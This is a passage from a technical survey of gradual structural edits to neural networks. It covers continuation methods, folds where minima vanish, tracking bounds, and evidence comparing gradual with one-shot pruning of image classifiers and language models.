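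With more variables, the condition is no longer sufficient. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) gives an example of a two-variable system that meets the condition and still tips. In such a system, an instant jump and a very slow change should both work, so it presumably tips at speeds in between.

### Minima that vanish

Sometimes the minimum itself disappears. Consider

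f(w, t) = w⁴/4 − w²/2 + tw

At t = 0 this loss has two equally deep minima, at w = −1 and w = 1. Suppose the trained network is at the right-hand one. As t grows, the term tw lowers the loss on the left and raises it on the right. The right-hand minimum satisfies w³ − w + t = 0, and its curvature is 3w² − 1. It moves left and becomes flatter until, at w = 0.577 and t = 0.385, its curvature reaches zero and it vanishes. For larger t, the loss slopes down from there all the way to the left-hand minimum.

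No schedule can prevent this. By the formula above, the minimum moves at a speed of 1/(3w² − 1) per unit of t, which is 0.5 at w = 1 and 12.5 at w = 0.6, and then grows without limit. The lag bound v/(ημ) also breaks down, because v grows while μ shrinks to zero. Whether t rises slowly or jumps straight to 1, the weight ends up at w = −1.32.

The loss can also be misleading here. The right-hand valley floor rises from −0.25 to 0.083 before it vanishes, and at that moment the left-hand floor is at −0.667. (The loss can be negative because only differences matter in this example.) Someone watching the loss during a slow edit would see it rise slowly and then drop suddenly. The drop is good if the only goal is a low loss, but it also means that the original solution has been lost.

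Mathematicians call the point where a minimum vanishes a fold, because the curve of solutions turns back there. Pseudo-arclength continuation, a method from the 1970s, can follow the curve around the fold by measuring progress as distance along the curve and letting t decrease for a while. In the example, the curve turns at t = 0.385, follows the hilltop between the valleys back to t = −0.385, then turns again and follows the left-hand minimum. The method therefore reaches t = 1, but with the other solution.

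A fold partway along the path is less serious if a suitable minimum exists again at t = 1, because a different path between the same two networks may avoid the fold. This is one reason the choice of intermediate architectures matters.

### From solving equations to training networks

Pathak and Paffenroth trace the use of gradual deformation for solving nonlinear equations back to at least 1934. One solves an easy equation, changes it slightly towards the hard one, and uses the old solution as the starting guess for the new equation. Computer vision researchers adopted a similar idea in the 1980s under the name of graduated optimization, which blurs a complicated loss and then gradually sharpens it. The blurred loss is an average over nearby points:

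f_δ(w) = average of f(w + δu)

where u is a random vector of length at most 1. A large δ smooths away small valleys, so gradient descent can find the big ones.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, identified a class of functions for which this method provably finds the lowest point overall. Halving δ must move the minimum of the blurred loss by at most δ/2, and the blurred loss must be bowl-shaped within 3δ of its minimum. These are essentially the tracking example's requirements of limited movement and a wide enough basin. For such functions, gradient descent with noisy slope estimates comes within ε of the lowest loss in roughly 1/ε² steps.

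Curriculum learning, which became popular around 2009, applies the idea to training by giving a network easy examples before hard ones. Pathak and Paffenroth distinguish such data curricula from model curricula, which change the network itself, for instance from linear to nonlinear. A gradual structural change resembles a model curriculum that starts with a fully trained network.

Ordinary training may already contain some graduated optimization. Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, argue that the noise in stochastic gradient descent blurs the loss by itself. In the simplest case, the amount of blur is

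δ = ητ/√b

where b is the number of examples per batch and τ measures how much their slopes vary. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the blur to a tenth, and using four times as many examples halves it. The usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training would then sharpen the problem little by little.

Deliberately adding blur has worked less well. Sato and Iiduka (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on 16 standard mathematical functions of 50 variables, and on several of these it clearly beat two well-known search methods. But when they trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11.2 million weights, the added noise made training worse than the ordinary method unless it was close to zero, where the two performed equally well. Hazan and colleagues had reported faster training with a network of 23,860 weights,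 so Sato and Iiduka suspect the number of weights is the problem, though they have no theoretical explanation.

Choosing a schedule is also difficult. In *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that results can depend heavily on the schedule and that there is no clear principle for constructing the intermediate problems. For blurring with Gaussian noise, a 1996 theorem they cite guarantees a continuous path under mild conditions, but structural edits have no such guarantee.

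### A proof for jumps with training in between

*Convergence Analysis of Homotopy-SGD for Non-Convex Optimization* (Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues, 2020) contains the proof most relevant to structural edits. Its algorithm raises t by a small amount ε, takes k steps of stochastic gradient descent, and repeats, as part-by-part schedules also do.

They don't require a bowl-shaped loss. Instead they use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

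½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ · (f − f\*)

where f\* is the lowest loss in the region. The condition says that the ground slopes wherever the loss is above f\*, so training cannot stall halfway down. It only has to hold while the excess loss, f − f\*, is below some height B. Let c be the greatest rate at which the edit can raise the excess loss, n the level that noise contributes, and ρ = 1 − ημ. If the average excess loss starts at or below r, it is back at or below r after every round, provided that

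ε ≤ (B − r)/c and ε ≤ ((1 − ρᵏ)r − n)/(ρᵏc)

The left limit keeps a jump from raising the loss out of the safe region, and the right limit keeps the rise small enough for k training steps to undo.

To see how the limits interact, take the invented values B = 1, r = 0.2, c = 10, n = 0.05 and ημ = 0.01. With 100 training steps per jump, ε can be at most 0.021, so the edit takes 48 jumps and 4,800 steps. With 200 steps per jump, ε can be 0.08, so the edit takes only 13 jumps and 2,600 steps. With 300 steps per jump, the height of the safe region now limits ε, so the edit still takes 13 jumps and the total rises to 3,900 steps. Baroni and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they chose the gaps between removals in GPT-2.

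### Experiments on neural networks

The experiments behind this theory are small. Gargiani and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units to fit a noisy sine wave, starting with an easier curve and gradually changing the target. The network reached a loss of 0.1 about four times as fast as with ordinary training. They acknowledge that they could not check their assumptions for this network.

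Chen and Hao (2019), in *A homotopy training algorithm for fully connected neural networks*, changed the structure itself. They trained a small network, then used a gate to shift gradually from its output to that of a larger one. They grew the final layers of four image classifiers this way. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the error rate from 7.83% to 7.02% for the smallest classifier and from 6.35% to 5.88% for the largest. Their proof that a solution path exists covers only bowl-shaped losses. They say that for other losses the path may branch and is hard to analyse.

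Pathak and Paffenroth tested pseudo-arclength continuation on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, gradually turning a linear network into a nonlinear one. A one-layer classifier reached 78.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 81.4% when they raised t in fixed steps, and 83.4% when they followed the curve by its length. When they gradually changed the brightness of the images instead, fixed steps gave 82.7%, but the arclength method gave 77.2%. These are single results on a very easy task, so they are weak evidence that folds cause trouble in real networks.

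Researchers have since applied the idea in other fields. *Identity-Paired Progressive Depth Training* (2026) uses the implicit function theorem to follow solutions as new layers gradually take effect in a quantum circuit. *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Operator Learning through Multi-Stage Curriculum Training* (2026) trains networks on physics equations in separate stages and interprets the stages as a generalized form of homotopy.

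### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

The implicit function theorem requires the loss to curve in every direction at the minimum, and in deep networks it usually doesn't. In many of them, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged. The minimum is then a flat valley instead of a single point, and the formula for dw\*/dt involves dividing by zero. The condition that Gargiani and colleagues use suits these networks better because it allows a connected set of equally good solutions.

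The tracking bound becomes nearly useless where the curvature is tiny but not zero. With the best step size, Madden and colleagues' bound on the lag is (κ + 1)/2 times the distance the minimum moves per step, where κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If κ is 10,000, the weights could trail the minimum by about 5,000 times that distance. But a lag in a flat direction adds little to the loss. With a curvature of 0.0001, being 10 away from the minimum adds only 0.005.

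Pretrained models often haven't reached a minimum of the loss, which is why Heimersheim's control models improved with fine-tuning alone. During a gradual edit, training therefore continues to move the model towards a minimum as well as following the minimum as it shifts.

The theorems also assume simpler training methods than engineers use. Engineers train most language models using optimizers with momentum, so each step partly repeats the previous one. Madden and colleagues show that momentum reduces the lag behind a steadily moving bowl. But they also construct a bowl whose minimum stays fixed while its steep and shallow directions swap at every step. A standard momentum method diverges on this bowl if κ is 6 or more, whereas plain gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the minimum in two steps.

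Finally, most of the proofs assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change anywhere on the landscape. Sato and Iiduka (2023) suggest that removing normalization makes this assumption less realistic. In simple deep networks without normalization, the loss can grow as the size of the weights raised to the power of the number of layers. Normalization prevents this growth. Their argument doesn't cover transformers, but it is consistent with the exploding gradients that Baroni and colleagues observed.

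The theory explains why a threshold might exist but cannot predict where it lies for a particular model. Predicting this would require knowing the width of the basin, the relevant curvatures and how far the minimum will move, all of which can change during the edit.

### Finding a solution and keeping one

Most of these network experiments use continuation to find a good solution from scratch. The easy starting problem has no value in itself, so training can fall into a different valley along the way as long as that valley is good. But someone who edits a pretrained model already has a valuable solution and wants to keep it.

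Evidence about one of these aims is only weak evidence about the other. Blurring didn't lead to better solutions for ResNet18, but this doesn't show that a slow edit would fail to preserve an existing one. Chen and Hao's lower error rates don't show that their larger networks still relied on what the smaller ones had learned. The tracking bound and the theorem of Gargiani and colleagues are more relevant to keeping a solution, since they assume a good starting point and guarantee that training stays near the moving minimum.

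Staying near the minimum helps only if the loss there stays low. The theorem limits how far the loss can rise above f\*, but f\* can also increase during the edit, and no schedule can change its final value. This would explain the small gaps that remained in the normalization experiments.

An abrupt edit can also work if recovery training reaches another region of low loss. The Llama model that Xu and colleagues narrowed in one step may be an example, though its recovery took a quarter as many tokens as the original model's pretraining. We can't tell from the loss alone whether training returned to a version of the old solution or reached a new one.

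## Why does pruning a little at a time reach sparsities that one cut cannot?

Pruning is among the oldest and best-studied structural edits. Researchers have often found that many small cuts, with training in between, leave a better network than one large cut to the same sparsity. The tracking bound gives a general reason to expect this, but pruning also has its own difficulties, since someone has to choose which weights to remove and the removed weights can't help repair the damage.

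### Single cuts, rounds and curves

Most pruning methods give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. In magnitude pruning, the score is the weight's absolute value.

One-shot pruning makes the whole cut at once, while iterative magnitude pruning works in rounds. Each round trains the network to the end and then removes the smallest weights, typically 20% of those that remain. At that rate, 41% of the weights are left after four rounds, 17% after eight, and 9% after eleven.

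Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, added a step called rewinding. After each cut, they reset the surviving weights to the random values they had before training, then trained the network again. Their hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that can be trained alone to the same accuracy in no more training steps. They call these smaller networks winning tickets. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, they found winning tickets with as few as 3.6% of the original 266,000 weights. When they gave the same tickets new random starting values, accuracy began to fall with 21% of the weights remaining.

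On this easy task, a single cut did almost as well as gradual pruning, keeping accuracy above the full network's until only 5.2% of the weights were left. Gradual pruning lowered that limit to 3.6%, but took about 15 rounds of training.

The original procedure failed on larger image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights and rewound those weights to their values at the start of training. After retraining, its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's, no better than if they had removed weights at random. Rewinding to a point slightly later in training solved the problem. But so much retraining defeats the purpose of lottery tickets, which was to reduce the computation needed for training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still describes an efficient search for accurate tickets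 near the start of training as an open problem.

Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, did without separate rounds. They made many small cuts during one training run, following a curve:

s(t) = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³

Here s(t) is the sparsity at training step t, s_i is the initial sparsity (usually 0) and s_f the final one. Pruning starts at step t₀ and continues for n intervals of Δt steps each. For a final sparsity of 90%, the curve gives these values:

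| Part of the pruning period completed | Sparsity | Share of surviving weights removed in this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52% | 52% |
| Half | 79% | 56% |
| Three quarters | 89% | 46% |
| All | 90% | 12% |

The aim is to prune quickly while the network still has many redundant weights and to slow down as they run out. But the fraction of the remaining weights removed at each step hardly drops until the last quarter of pruning.

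Zhu and Gupta used this curve to remove half of the weights of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and its accuracy went from 78.1% to 78.0%. At 87.5% sparsity, accuracy was 74.6%. During pruning to that level, it went through what they call a "near-catastrophic degradation" and then recovered almost as quickly. An older type of language model, with 66 million weights, had a perplexity of 78.5 before pruning, 77.5 at 80% sparsity and 87.8 at 95%. Varying the gap between cuts from 100 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference. These results show that gradual pruning works, but Zhu and Gupta compared it with training smaller networks, not with a single large cut.

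### Why importance scores go stale

Setting weight wᵢ to zero is a step of length |wᵢ| away from the minimum, so the Hessian gives an estimate of its cost:

cost of removing wᵢ ≈ ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by an estimated 0.5, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 raises it by only 0.005. Magnitude pruning would wrongly remove the first weight because it ignores curvature. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from around 1990, ranks weights by this estimated increase in loss. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

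Removing several weights at once costs approximately

½ΣᵢΣⱼHᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

where both sums run over all the removed weights. This includes terms for pairs of weights, which the individual scores leave out. Consider a network with two weights and the loss

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Suppose training has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss is 0. Removing either weight raises the loss to 0.5, so each has a score of 0.5. Removing both raises it to 2, twice the sum of the scores, because each score was measured with the other weight still in place. If only w₁ is removed, retraining moves w₂ to 2 and brings the loss back to 0. The score of w₂ is now 2, four times what it was before the first cut.

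A third weight shows how an outdated score can do permanent damage. Let the loss be

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (w₃ − 1)²

with all three weights at 1. Their scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Someone who wants to keep only one weight and makes a single cut will remove w₁ and w₂. The loss rises to 2, and no amount of retraining can lower it, because w₃ is already at its best value. Someone who works in two rounds removes w₁, retrains w₂ to 2, and calculates the scores again. Now w₃ is the cheaper one to remove, and the final loss is 1. Magnitude pruning would also make the right choice in the second round, since w₂ has grown to twice the size of w₃.

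The same problem appears when researchers remove whole layers from language models. *Prune&Comp* (2025) notes that removing several layers together can do far more harm than their separate effects would suggest. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), recalculating the scores as layers were removed gave better results overall than ranking all the layers once and removing the bottom 25%, though the single ranking did slightly better on a few tests. According to *Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT* (2026), retraining between cuts also changes the ranking, and a redundant part may become critical once its neighbours are removed.

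Each removal damages the model, so scores recalculated without repairing it are less reliable. *Prune&Comp* therefore compensates for each missing layer before choosing the next one to remove.

### How much a single cut can remove

Even with perfect scores, there would be a limit to how much one cut could remove. Paul, Chen and colleagues investigated this limit in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), using three image classifiers. In each round they removed 20% of the weights and rewound the rest to their values from early in training. They call a pruned network "matching" if its error is within the normal variation between full networks trained separately.

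The points that retraining can reach after a cut form a subspace. If a network has 1,000 weights and loses 200, the subspace has 800 dimensions. The solution from before the cut lies in a region of equally low error, which contains every point that can be reached from that solution in a straight line without the error rising along the way. Retraining can return to this region only if the subspace passes through it.

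Paul and colleagues found that in the early rounds, the network was still inside the region immediately after the cut. In later rounds the cut pushed it outside, and retraining brought it back. Eventually the subspace no longer seemed to meet the region, and the retrained network stayed outside with a higher error. At high sparsities, successive solutions were linearly connected as long as both were matching. The connection broke at the sparsity where the networks stopped matching.

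On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each matching network was connected to its neighbours in the series, but a barrier separated the earliest from the last. Small cuts can therefore follow a valley that bends. This doesn't prove that a single cut could never reach the last network, but the region around the original network would be a poor guide to finding it.

Staying in the same region isn't always necessary either. In two of the three classifiers, a small barrier separated the full network from the one after the first cut, yet the two networks were equally accurate. A network with 80% of its weights left still has many good solutions. Once most of the weights are gone, other good solutions are hard to find, so staying connected to a known one matters much more.

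Rewinding moves the weights far from the trained solution, so Paul and colleagues tested how retraining brings them back. They took the rewound network from before a cut and shifted its weights in a random direction, by the same distance the cut would have moved them. Whenever the normal procedure produced a matching network, the shifted network also trained to a solution connected to the old one. Training was therefore already stable enough by the rewind point to withstand a disturbance of that size.

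#### The threshold

To estimate the limit, Paul and colleagues used an earlier result about when a random subspace meets a low-loss region. They approximated the region as an ellipsoid. If the tolerated rise in loss is ε and the curvature in direction i is λᵢ, the region extends in that direction to a radius of

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

Let D be the number of weights before the cut and R the distance that the cut moves the network. A random subspace probably meets the region if it has more dimensions than

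d\* = D − Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

so the sum is the number of weights that one cut can remove. A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if the region extends much further than R, and almost 0 if the region is much narrower. Roughly speaking, each sufficiently flat direction makes room for removing one more weight.

Take a network with 1,000 weights whose low-loss region has a radius of 10 in 900 directions and 0.1 in the other 100. With a tolerance of 0.005, these radii correspond to curvatures of 0.0001 and 1. If the cut moves the network by a distance of 1, the sum is

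900 · 100/101 + 100 · 0.01/1.01 ≈ 892

and about 89% of the weights can go. If the cut moves it by 10, the sum is

900 · 100/200 + 100 · 0.01/100.01 ≈ 450

and only about 45% can go.

The distance R depends on the cut, because it is the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Suppose R would be 20 if all 1,000 weights were removed. Removing a random quarter of them moves the network by about 10, which is safe because the limit at that distance is 45%. Removing a random half moves it by about 14.1, which is unsafe because the limit at that distance is 30%. The largest safe random cut is about 37%. But if the 500 weights smallest in magnitude account for only 5% of the sum of squares, removing them moves the network by only about 4.5. The limit at that distance is 75%, so this cut is safe.

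#### Where the prediction failed

Paul and colleagues estimated the curvatures of their networks and tried cuts of 10% to 90% after various rounds. For random pruning, the threshold predicted fairly well which networks would match after retraining. The threshold fell with each round because the landscape became sharper as the network became sparser, so a cut that is safe early can be too large later.

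Magnitude pruning sometimes succeeded beyond the predicted limit. Paul and colleagues found that removing the smallest weights moved the network in flatter directions than removing random ones. The formula accounts for small weights moving the network less, but it misses this second advantage because it treats the subspace as random. Why small weights tend to lie in flat directions remained an open question.

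Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, mainly blame inaccurate curvature estimates instead. Standard methods have trouble measuring curvatures close to zero, which matter most in the formula because they belong to the flattest directions. This concern is reasonable but probably isn't the whole explanation, because errors in the curvatures should also have affected the predictions for random pruning, and those were good. Zhang and colleagues also object that the earlier analysis ignores the size of the weights, but that objection is hard to reconcile with the fact that the formula includes R.

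Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show that a single cut can also reach high sparsity. They trained eight combinations of image classifier and dataset with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives most weights almost to zero. A single magnitude cut could then remove between 95.7% and 99.2% of the weights before performance suffered, and Zhang and colleagues' predictions were within about half a percentage point of these figures. When the removed weights are almost zero, R is tiny and even a huge cut hardly changes the network. In a sense, though, this pruning was gradual too, because the penalty had been shrinking the weights throughout training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower limits no longer coincide when the removed weights are larger.

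#### Choosing the size of each cut

If the share that can safely be removed changes from round to round, always removing 20% is inefficient. Paul and colleagues devised a rule for setting the size of each cut. After training, they try cuts of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, and measure the training loss along the straight line from the network before the cut to the network immediately after it. They then choose the largest cut that keeps this loss below a threshold, which is the full network's loss plus its normal variation between batches. Testing a cut this way requires no retraining.

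On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a ResNet-18 was pruned to 9% of its weights in 7 rounds instead of 11, which saved about a third of the computation with no loss of accuracy. The rule helped less on ImageNet, because even the first safe cuts were close to 20%. The rule also never removes less than 20%, so in late rounds a cut can move the network out of the low-error region, and retraining must bring it back.

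### Retraining has to produce new small weights

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so immediately after a cut none are left near zero. If retraining doesn't create new small weights, the next cut has to remove larger ones, which moves the network further. In the threshold formula, R then grows and the safe share shrinks.

Whether new small weights appear depends on how the network is retrained. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three methods:

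- Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at the low learning rate with which training ended.
- Weight rewinding returns both the surviving weights and the learning rate to an earlier point in training.
- Learning rate rewinding keeps the final weights but repeats the original schedule of learning rates, including the high ones.

Both kinds of rewinding gave more accurate networks than fine-tuning, and learning rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding. Learning rate rewinding shrank a ResNet-50 by a factor of 5.96 without loss of accuracy. This took eight rounds, each of which removed 20% of the remaining weights and lasted as long as the original training.

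Learning rate rewinding keeps the final weights, so going back to earlier weights can't explain the difference. Paul and colleagues found that both kinds of rewinding restored a supply of small weights, whereas fine-tuning left the distribution of weights much as it was after the cut.

Part of the reason may be weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, in proportion to the learning rate. With the settings that Paul and colleagues used for ResNet-20, a weight that has no effect on the loss would lose about 96% of its size in the first half of training. At a hundredth of that learning rate, it would lose only about 6% over the entire run. In their fine-tuning experiments, Paul and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak and also switched off weight decay, so they can't say which change mattered more.

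A shortage of small weights is unlikely to be the only problem with fine-tuning. Renda and colleagues found that rewinding also did better after a single large cut, at least at high sparsities, even though there was no later cut to benefit from small weights. A high learning rate may help the network move further and find a better solution with its remaining weights. Zhu and Gupta had already noticed that networks recover poorly if they are pruned while the learning rate is very low. They also warned against pruning while it is very high, because the weights may not have settled enough for it to be clear which ones matter.

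### What language models confirm and revise

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers with fewer than 30 million weights. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested gradual pruning on language models with up to 70 billion. Their method, ETAPS, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of corrections to the weights that remain. It prunes in 32 stages, following Zhu and Gupta's curve. ETAPS scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the average steepness of the loss in its direction since the last cut, so each cut uses up-to-date scores.

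For LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, they compared this schedule with a single cut. Both versions had the same number of training steps and corrections. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text, where the unpruned model scores 5.47:

| Sparsity | One cut | 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.54 | 6.66 |
| 70% | 11.47 | 10.99 |
| 90% | 34.17 | 20.98 |

At 50% sparsity, the single cut did as well as the gradual schedule. This fits *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), which found that a single cut with enough retraining is often better below about 80%. At 90%, the difference in perplexity corresponds to a loss difference of 0.49, about ten times the gap that remained in most normalization experiments.

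Four stages were enough to bring the perplexity at 90% sparsity down to 22.04. On this curve, the first of four cuts removes 52% of the weights, which is about as much as the model tolerates in one cut. Increasing the number of stages to 32 helped only a little more. The distribution of training steps mattered about twice as much as the extra stages. ETAPS trains for only 8 steps after the first cut and 248 after the last, and making all the intervals equal raised perplexity from 20.98 to 23.19.

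Other variants show that the gradual schedule depends heavily on training the corrections and on the score used to choose which weights to remove. Without training the corrections, perplexity at 90% was 463. With training but with magnitude as the only score, it was 32.64, hardly better than a single cut with the better score. Small cuts apparently help little if they remove the wrong weights. Randrianantenaina and colleagues report no single magnitude-based cut followed by the same training of corrections, so their experiments don't separate the benefit of smaller steps from the benefit of fresh scores, and much of the advantage may well come from the scores.

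They attribute the failure of the single cut to its size, which is too much for a small set of corrections to repair. More corrections would probably not have closed the gap. When they made a single cut with another scoring method and then trained all the remaining weights on the same amount of text, perplexity was still 31.27. (All of these are single runs, and they tuned the learning rate only at 90% sparsity.)

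None of these models is matching in the sense that Paul and colleagues use. At 90% sparsity, the gradually pruned LLaMA-2-7B averaged 38.8% on seven tests, compared with 60.2% for the unpruned model and about 32% for the worst single cuts without retraining. Even at 50% sparsity, its loss was 0.2 higher than before pruning. The experiments confirm that small cuts do less damage than one large cut at high sparsity. Small cuts can preserve the abilities of some image classifiers at high sparsity, but these experiments don't show that they can do the same for a language model.

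In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) pruned language models during pretraining and reached a different explanation of what a gradual schedule does. Their models had 58 to 468 million weights, and they removed between 20% and 80% of the prunable ones. For a fixed amount of computation, starting to prune a quarter of the way through training and finishing at three quarters was best or nearly best. Pruning for longer made the 80% sparse models worse because it left them too little time to recover at their final size. The jumps in loss after individual cuts had almost no effect on the result.

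The final loss followed the same formula as for ordinary models if they replaced the number of weights with its average over the course of training:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

Here N̄ is the average number of weights, D is now the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The predictions were off by 0.016 on average. According to this formula, a gradually pruned model does well because it had many weights for much of its training, and how it lost them doesn't matter. A single cut at the right moment would give the same average, so it should work equally well. Jin and colleagues did not test a single cut; even their fastest schedule spread the cuts over a quarter of the training computation.

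## Does the advantage of gradual schedules survive a fair comparison?

Many of the experiments that favour gradual pruning also gave the gradually pruned network more training. Renda and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 in eight rounds and repeated its original training of 90 passes through the data after each one, which added 720 passes in all. A single cut followed by one such run would have added only 90. The gradual procedure also returned to a high learning rate eight times instead of once, and it used eight sets of importance scores. Any of these extras might explain its success, even if the size of the cuts made no difference.

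### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, both schedules start from the same trained network, use the same scoring rule and end at the same sparsity. They also get the same total retraining, ideally measured in computation rather than steps, because each step takes more computation when the network still has most of its weights. Whoever runs the comparison has to tune the learning rate and training length equally carefully for both.

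Results gathered from different papers rarely meet these conditions. Cheng and colleagues cite a single cut that removed 31% of a small image transformer's computation and lowered its accuracy by 1.48 points, while a gradual method removed only 23% and lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. But the two methods also differed in other ways, and Cheng and colleagues warn that such differences can hide the effect of the schedule. When both schedules used the same scoring method, a ResNet-50 lost 14.1 points of accuracy after a single cut to 90% sparsity and 11.9 after gradual cuts. At 95% sparsity the losses were 31.3 and 30.9 points, so the schedule made little difference.

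Recomputing the scores between rounds can count as a real benefit of gradual pruning for someone choosing a procedure. But a test of whether small steps do less damage has to give the single cut an equally good choice of weights to remove.

Weight rewinding comes close to doing this. It resets the surviving weights after every round, so the final network results from one large cut to a partly trained network, followed by a single training run, and its weights never have to adapt to the intermediate sparsities. Renda and colleagues found that it nearly matched learning rate rewinding, which does carry the weights over from round to round, except on a translation network at high sparsity. Most of the benefit of pruning these networks gradually therefore seems to come from identifying which weights to keep. The result is less informative about preserving a trained network, because rewinding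 discards most of the training.

Fladmark, Justesen and Sajjad (2023), in *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks*, compared pruning a network in one cut with pruning it in repeated cuts. They reset the surviving weights to their original random values after each cut, so extra training could affect the result only through which weights were kept. The two schedules gave very similar accuracy until about half of the weights were gone, after which gradual pruning was slightly ahead. Beyond 90%, accuracy dropped steeply after a single cut, while the gradually pruned networks kept their accuracy longer.

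### Retraining until it stops helping

The broadest comparison so far is *One Shot vs. Iterative*, from August 2025. It covers three kinds of image classifier (ResNet, EfficientNet and a vision transformer) and a language model with 33 million weights. Each comparison used the same scoring rule and final sparsity for both schedules. All retraining used a tenth of the original learning rate, so the gradual runs gained nothing from returning to a high rate.

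The main innovation was a stopping rule that ended retraining once performance on held-out data had failed to improve for a set number of passes, and kept the best version up to then. A network that had lost most of its weights in one cut could therefore train for as long as training helped. The waiting period was shorter for gradual pruning, because each small cut leaves less to repair.

One gradual schedule removed a constant number of weights at each cut, and the other removed a constant share of the weights remaining. The constant share usually worked better. Suppose a network has to lose 80% of its weights in four cuts. With a constant number, each cut removes 20% of the original weights, so the last one removes half of what is left. With a constant share, every cut removes about 33% of what is left.

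With this stopping rule, a single cut consistently beat gradual pruning below about 80% sparsity, while the constant-share schedule was better at higher sparsity. The same crossover appeared when a ResNet was retrained for a fixed total number of passes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Up to 80% sparsity, the single cut was more accurate for every number of passes tested. This is good evidence that much of the usual preference for gradual pruning at moderate sparsity comes from retraining the single-cut networks too little.

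Gradual pruning did better for transformers, but that finding is less secure because each run ended when the model stopped improving, so training lengths could have differed. Even a single cut of 10% to 20% made the small language model worse, whereas its perplexity fell under gradual pruning. The paper attributes this fall to redundant weights, but further training on the same kind of text could have had the same effect. An unpruned control trained for equally long would show which explanation is right.

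Smaller steps were not always better, even at high sparsity. When a ResNet-18 lost 88% of its weights, both very small and very large steps reduced its accuracy. A hybrid schedule did best at almost every sparsity. It made 60% to 80% of the planned reduction in one cut, retrained for a long time, and then continued in small steps. Some of its lead may come from selection, since the experiments tried six to twelve versions of it for each target.

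### One-shot pruning of language models

Large language models can lose half of their weights in a single cut and still work without any retraining, if the pruning method chooses the weights well. A method called Wanda scores each weight by

|weight| × size of the input it receives

so it keeps a small weight if that weight multiplies a large input. SparseGPT uses curvature estimates to choose the weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Both need only a small sample of text, 128 sequences in the tests by Randrianantenaina and colleagues. For LLaMA-2-7B, SparseGPT took about four minutes on one processor.

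The table gives their results for OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta with a perplexity of 14.61 before pruning. The models in the last two rows had the same amount of training.

| Method | Perplexity at 50% sparsity | Perplexity at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One cut by magnitude, no training | 1,818 | about 27,000 |
| One cut with Wanda, no training | 18.39 | about 13,000 |
| One cut with SparseGPT, no training | 17.43 | 6,416 |
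| One cut with ETAPS scores, then training | 15.28 | 154.07 |
| Gradual cuts with ETAPS | 14.84 | 54.64 |

At 50% sparsity, the choice of which weights to remove matters far more than the schedule. SparseGPT raises the loss by 0.18 over the original, which is noticeable but far less severe than the collapse after magnitude pruning. Training reduces the gap to 0.04 after one cut and 0.02 after gradual cuts. At 90%, no single cut gives a usable model, and even the gradual result is poor.

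LLaMA-3.2-3B shows the same pattern. At 50% sparsity, its perplexity was 10.67 after one cut and 10.14 after gradual cuts. At 90%, it was 60.40 after one cut and 36.01 after gradual cuts. The near tie that the same team found for LLaMA-2-7B at 50% may therefore depend on the larger model having more weights to spare.

As with LLaMA-2-7B, only the gradual runs had fresh scores. But a repair method called SEFT does use up-to-date slopes of the loss after a single cut, to choose which removed weights to restore and which others to remove in their place. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, SEFT reached a perplexity of 38.71 after a cut with Wanda and 30.67 after one with SparseGPT. Gradual ETAPS reached 20.98 with the same amount of text. Revising the choice of weights afterwards evidently didn't make up for a bad initial cut, though SEFT and ETAPS differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate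 the effect of step size.

### Removing layers and width in one cut

Removing whole layers is a harder test, since each one may contain thousands of neurons that work together. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B, a language model with 32 layers and 15.6 billion weights. They repaired it with distillation, training the pruned model to match the original's output probabilities.

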